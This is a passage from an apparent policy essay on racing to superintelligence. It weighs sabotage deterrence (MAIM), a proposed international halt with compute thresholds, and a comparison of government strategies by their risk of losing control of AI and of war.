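In the 2013 model, the case for racing depends on e and on how likely each developer's AI is to be safe. Suppose a developer believes that an unhurried rival would have an 80% chance of building safe AI. At e = 0.5, stepping aside is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Even if the developer were certain to win, racing would be better only if its own AI had more than a 40% chance of being safe. At e = 1, stepping aside is worth nothing, so any chance of a safe victory justifies racing. People who think a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction will therefore accept very large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk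 of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

Racing reduces the time available for the work that would make it safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racers have less time to study AI at each level of capability before something stronger replaces it. They also have reason to use most of their researchers and AIs to improve capabilities or fend off rivals. Anyone who supports racing because they expect safety research to keep up has to explain how it could do so under those conditions.

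Racing could also start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how other governments might respond if they feared that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival. They might attack before the AI was ready.

### Threatening sabotage

A country that can't win the race may still be able to stop its rival from winning. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, others would sabotage the project. They could start with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest fully automated AI research as one line that nobody should cross.

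MAIM doesn't require a lead, and it makes one less useful because a country that pulls far ahead becomes a target. But Barnett and Scher list other requirements. Each side has to be able to see what the other is doing and disrupt it before the other can secretly reach superintelligence. Security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to get in. That conflicts with plans to protect a lead, such as Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's, which aim to shut rival governments out completely.

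AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes probably the strongest objection to deterrence. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm is much harder to see. DeepSeek R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A government might miss the breakthrough that mattered, or mistake a large cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Spying could also shorten the race, because a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

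Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want governments to reduce the danger by agreeing on inspections and gradually stronger responses. This is a fair reply, but a system with agreed inspections and limits is close to an arms control agreement.

Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Researchers at RAND argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined country towards less risky methods and make it put resources into protection. If so, sabotage might lower a rival's speed f during a pause without stopping the rival.

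Another dispute is about how much a short lead is worth. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time for sabotage. If it took only days or weeks, as another critic thinks it might, a rival would probably respond too late.

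### Giving up the lead by agreement

At a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI proposed stopping the race altogether. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. It lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks.

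They don't think the lead would help much anyway. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The agreement they propose therefore has to cover the whole world.

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
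| Less than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, so even R1 would exceed the limit. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, 16 H100s would need about six years to do 10^24 operations, but only about three weeks to do 10^22.

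The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because a limit on compute would otherwise weaken every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after about four years a model trained with 10^24 operations would match a present-day model trained with 10^26. At sixfold a year, it would take about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. AI 2040's agreement takes the opposite approach and has companies publish their algorithms.

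Under the proposal, countries that break the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions, and stronger action would remain possible. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that members of such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains that this assumes members could detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. An agreement therefore shares some of MAIM's visibility problems, although inspectors would reduce them.

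The most obvious objection is that governments won't sign. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist and suggest starting with transparency measures. They also concede that a country could break out of the agreement fairly quickly, because the chips would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give a decade or more of warning, but people would lose the benefits of current AI.

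The proposal is designed to take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model, since otherwise governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it. But by December 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already believed that their companies' strongest internal models were too unsafe to release. If they are right, an agreement would also have to require countries to lock up or delete those models, and Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that a country had deleted one.

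### Which strategies need a lead

Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. The risk ratings are theirs.

| Scenario | Does it need a lead? | Risk of losing control of AI | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development together, and later use them | No, unless one country pauses first | Low | Low |
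| US National Project: the government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI worldwide | Yes, until the end | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | Only if a company wants to slow down alone | High | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold each other back | No | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments by two researchers who favour a halt, but their list of what could go wrong with a US National Project is useful even to someone who disagrees with them. An insufficient lead is only the first of its seven entries. The others are the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, technical limits, misalignment, failure to turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage, and abuse of power.

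Suppose the project had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each of these seven failures. It would avoid them all only 21% of the time, and a guaranteed lead would raise that to just 26%. This calculation understates the value of a lead, because extra time should also make misalignment less likely, but it shows why a long lead wouldn't be enough.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* takes Barnett and Scher's comparison to show that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. That is an advantage, but a plan with one very unlikely condition can still be worse than a plan with several likely ones. A worldwide agreement may be that unlikely.

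Even a short lead could help bring about an agreement. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could pause first and negotiate while still ahead, which would also show China that it took the danger seriously. But if the United States paused alone, the pause might last only six months, less time than it would take to prepare AI 2040's monitoring equipment.
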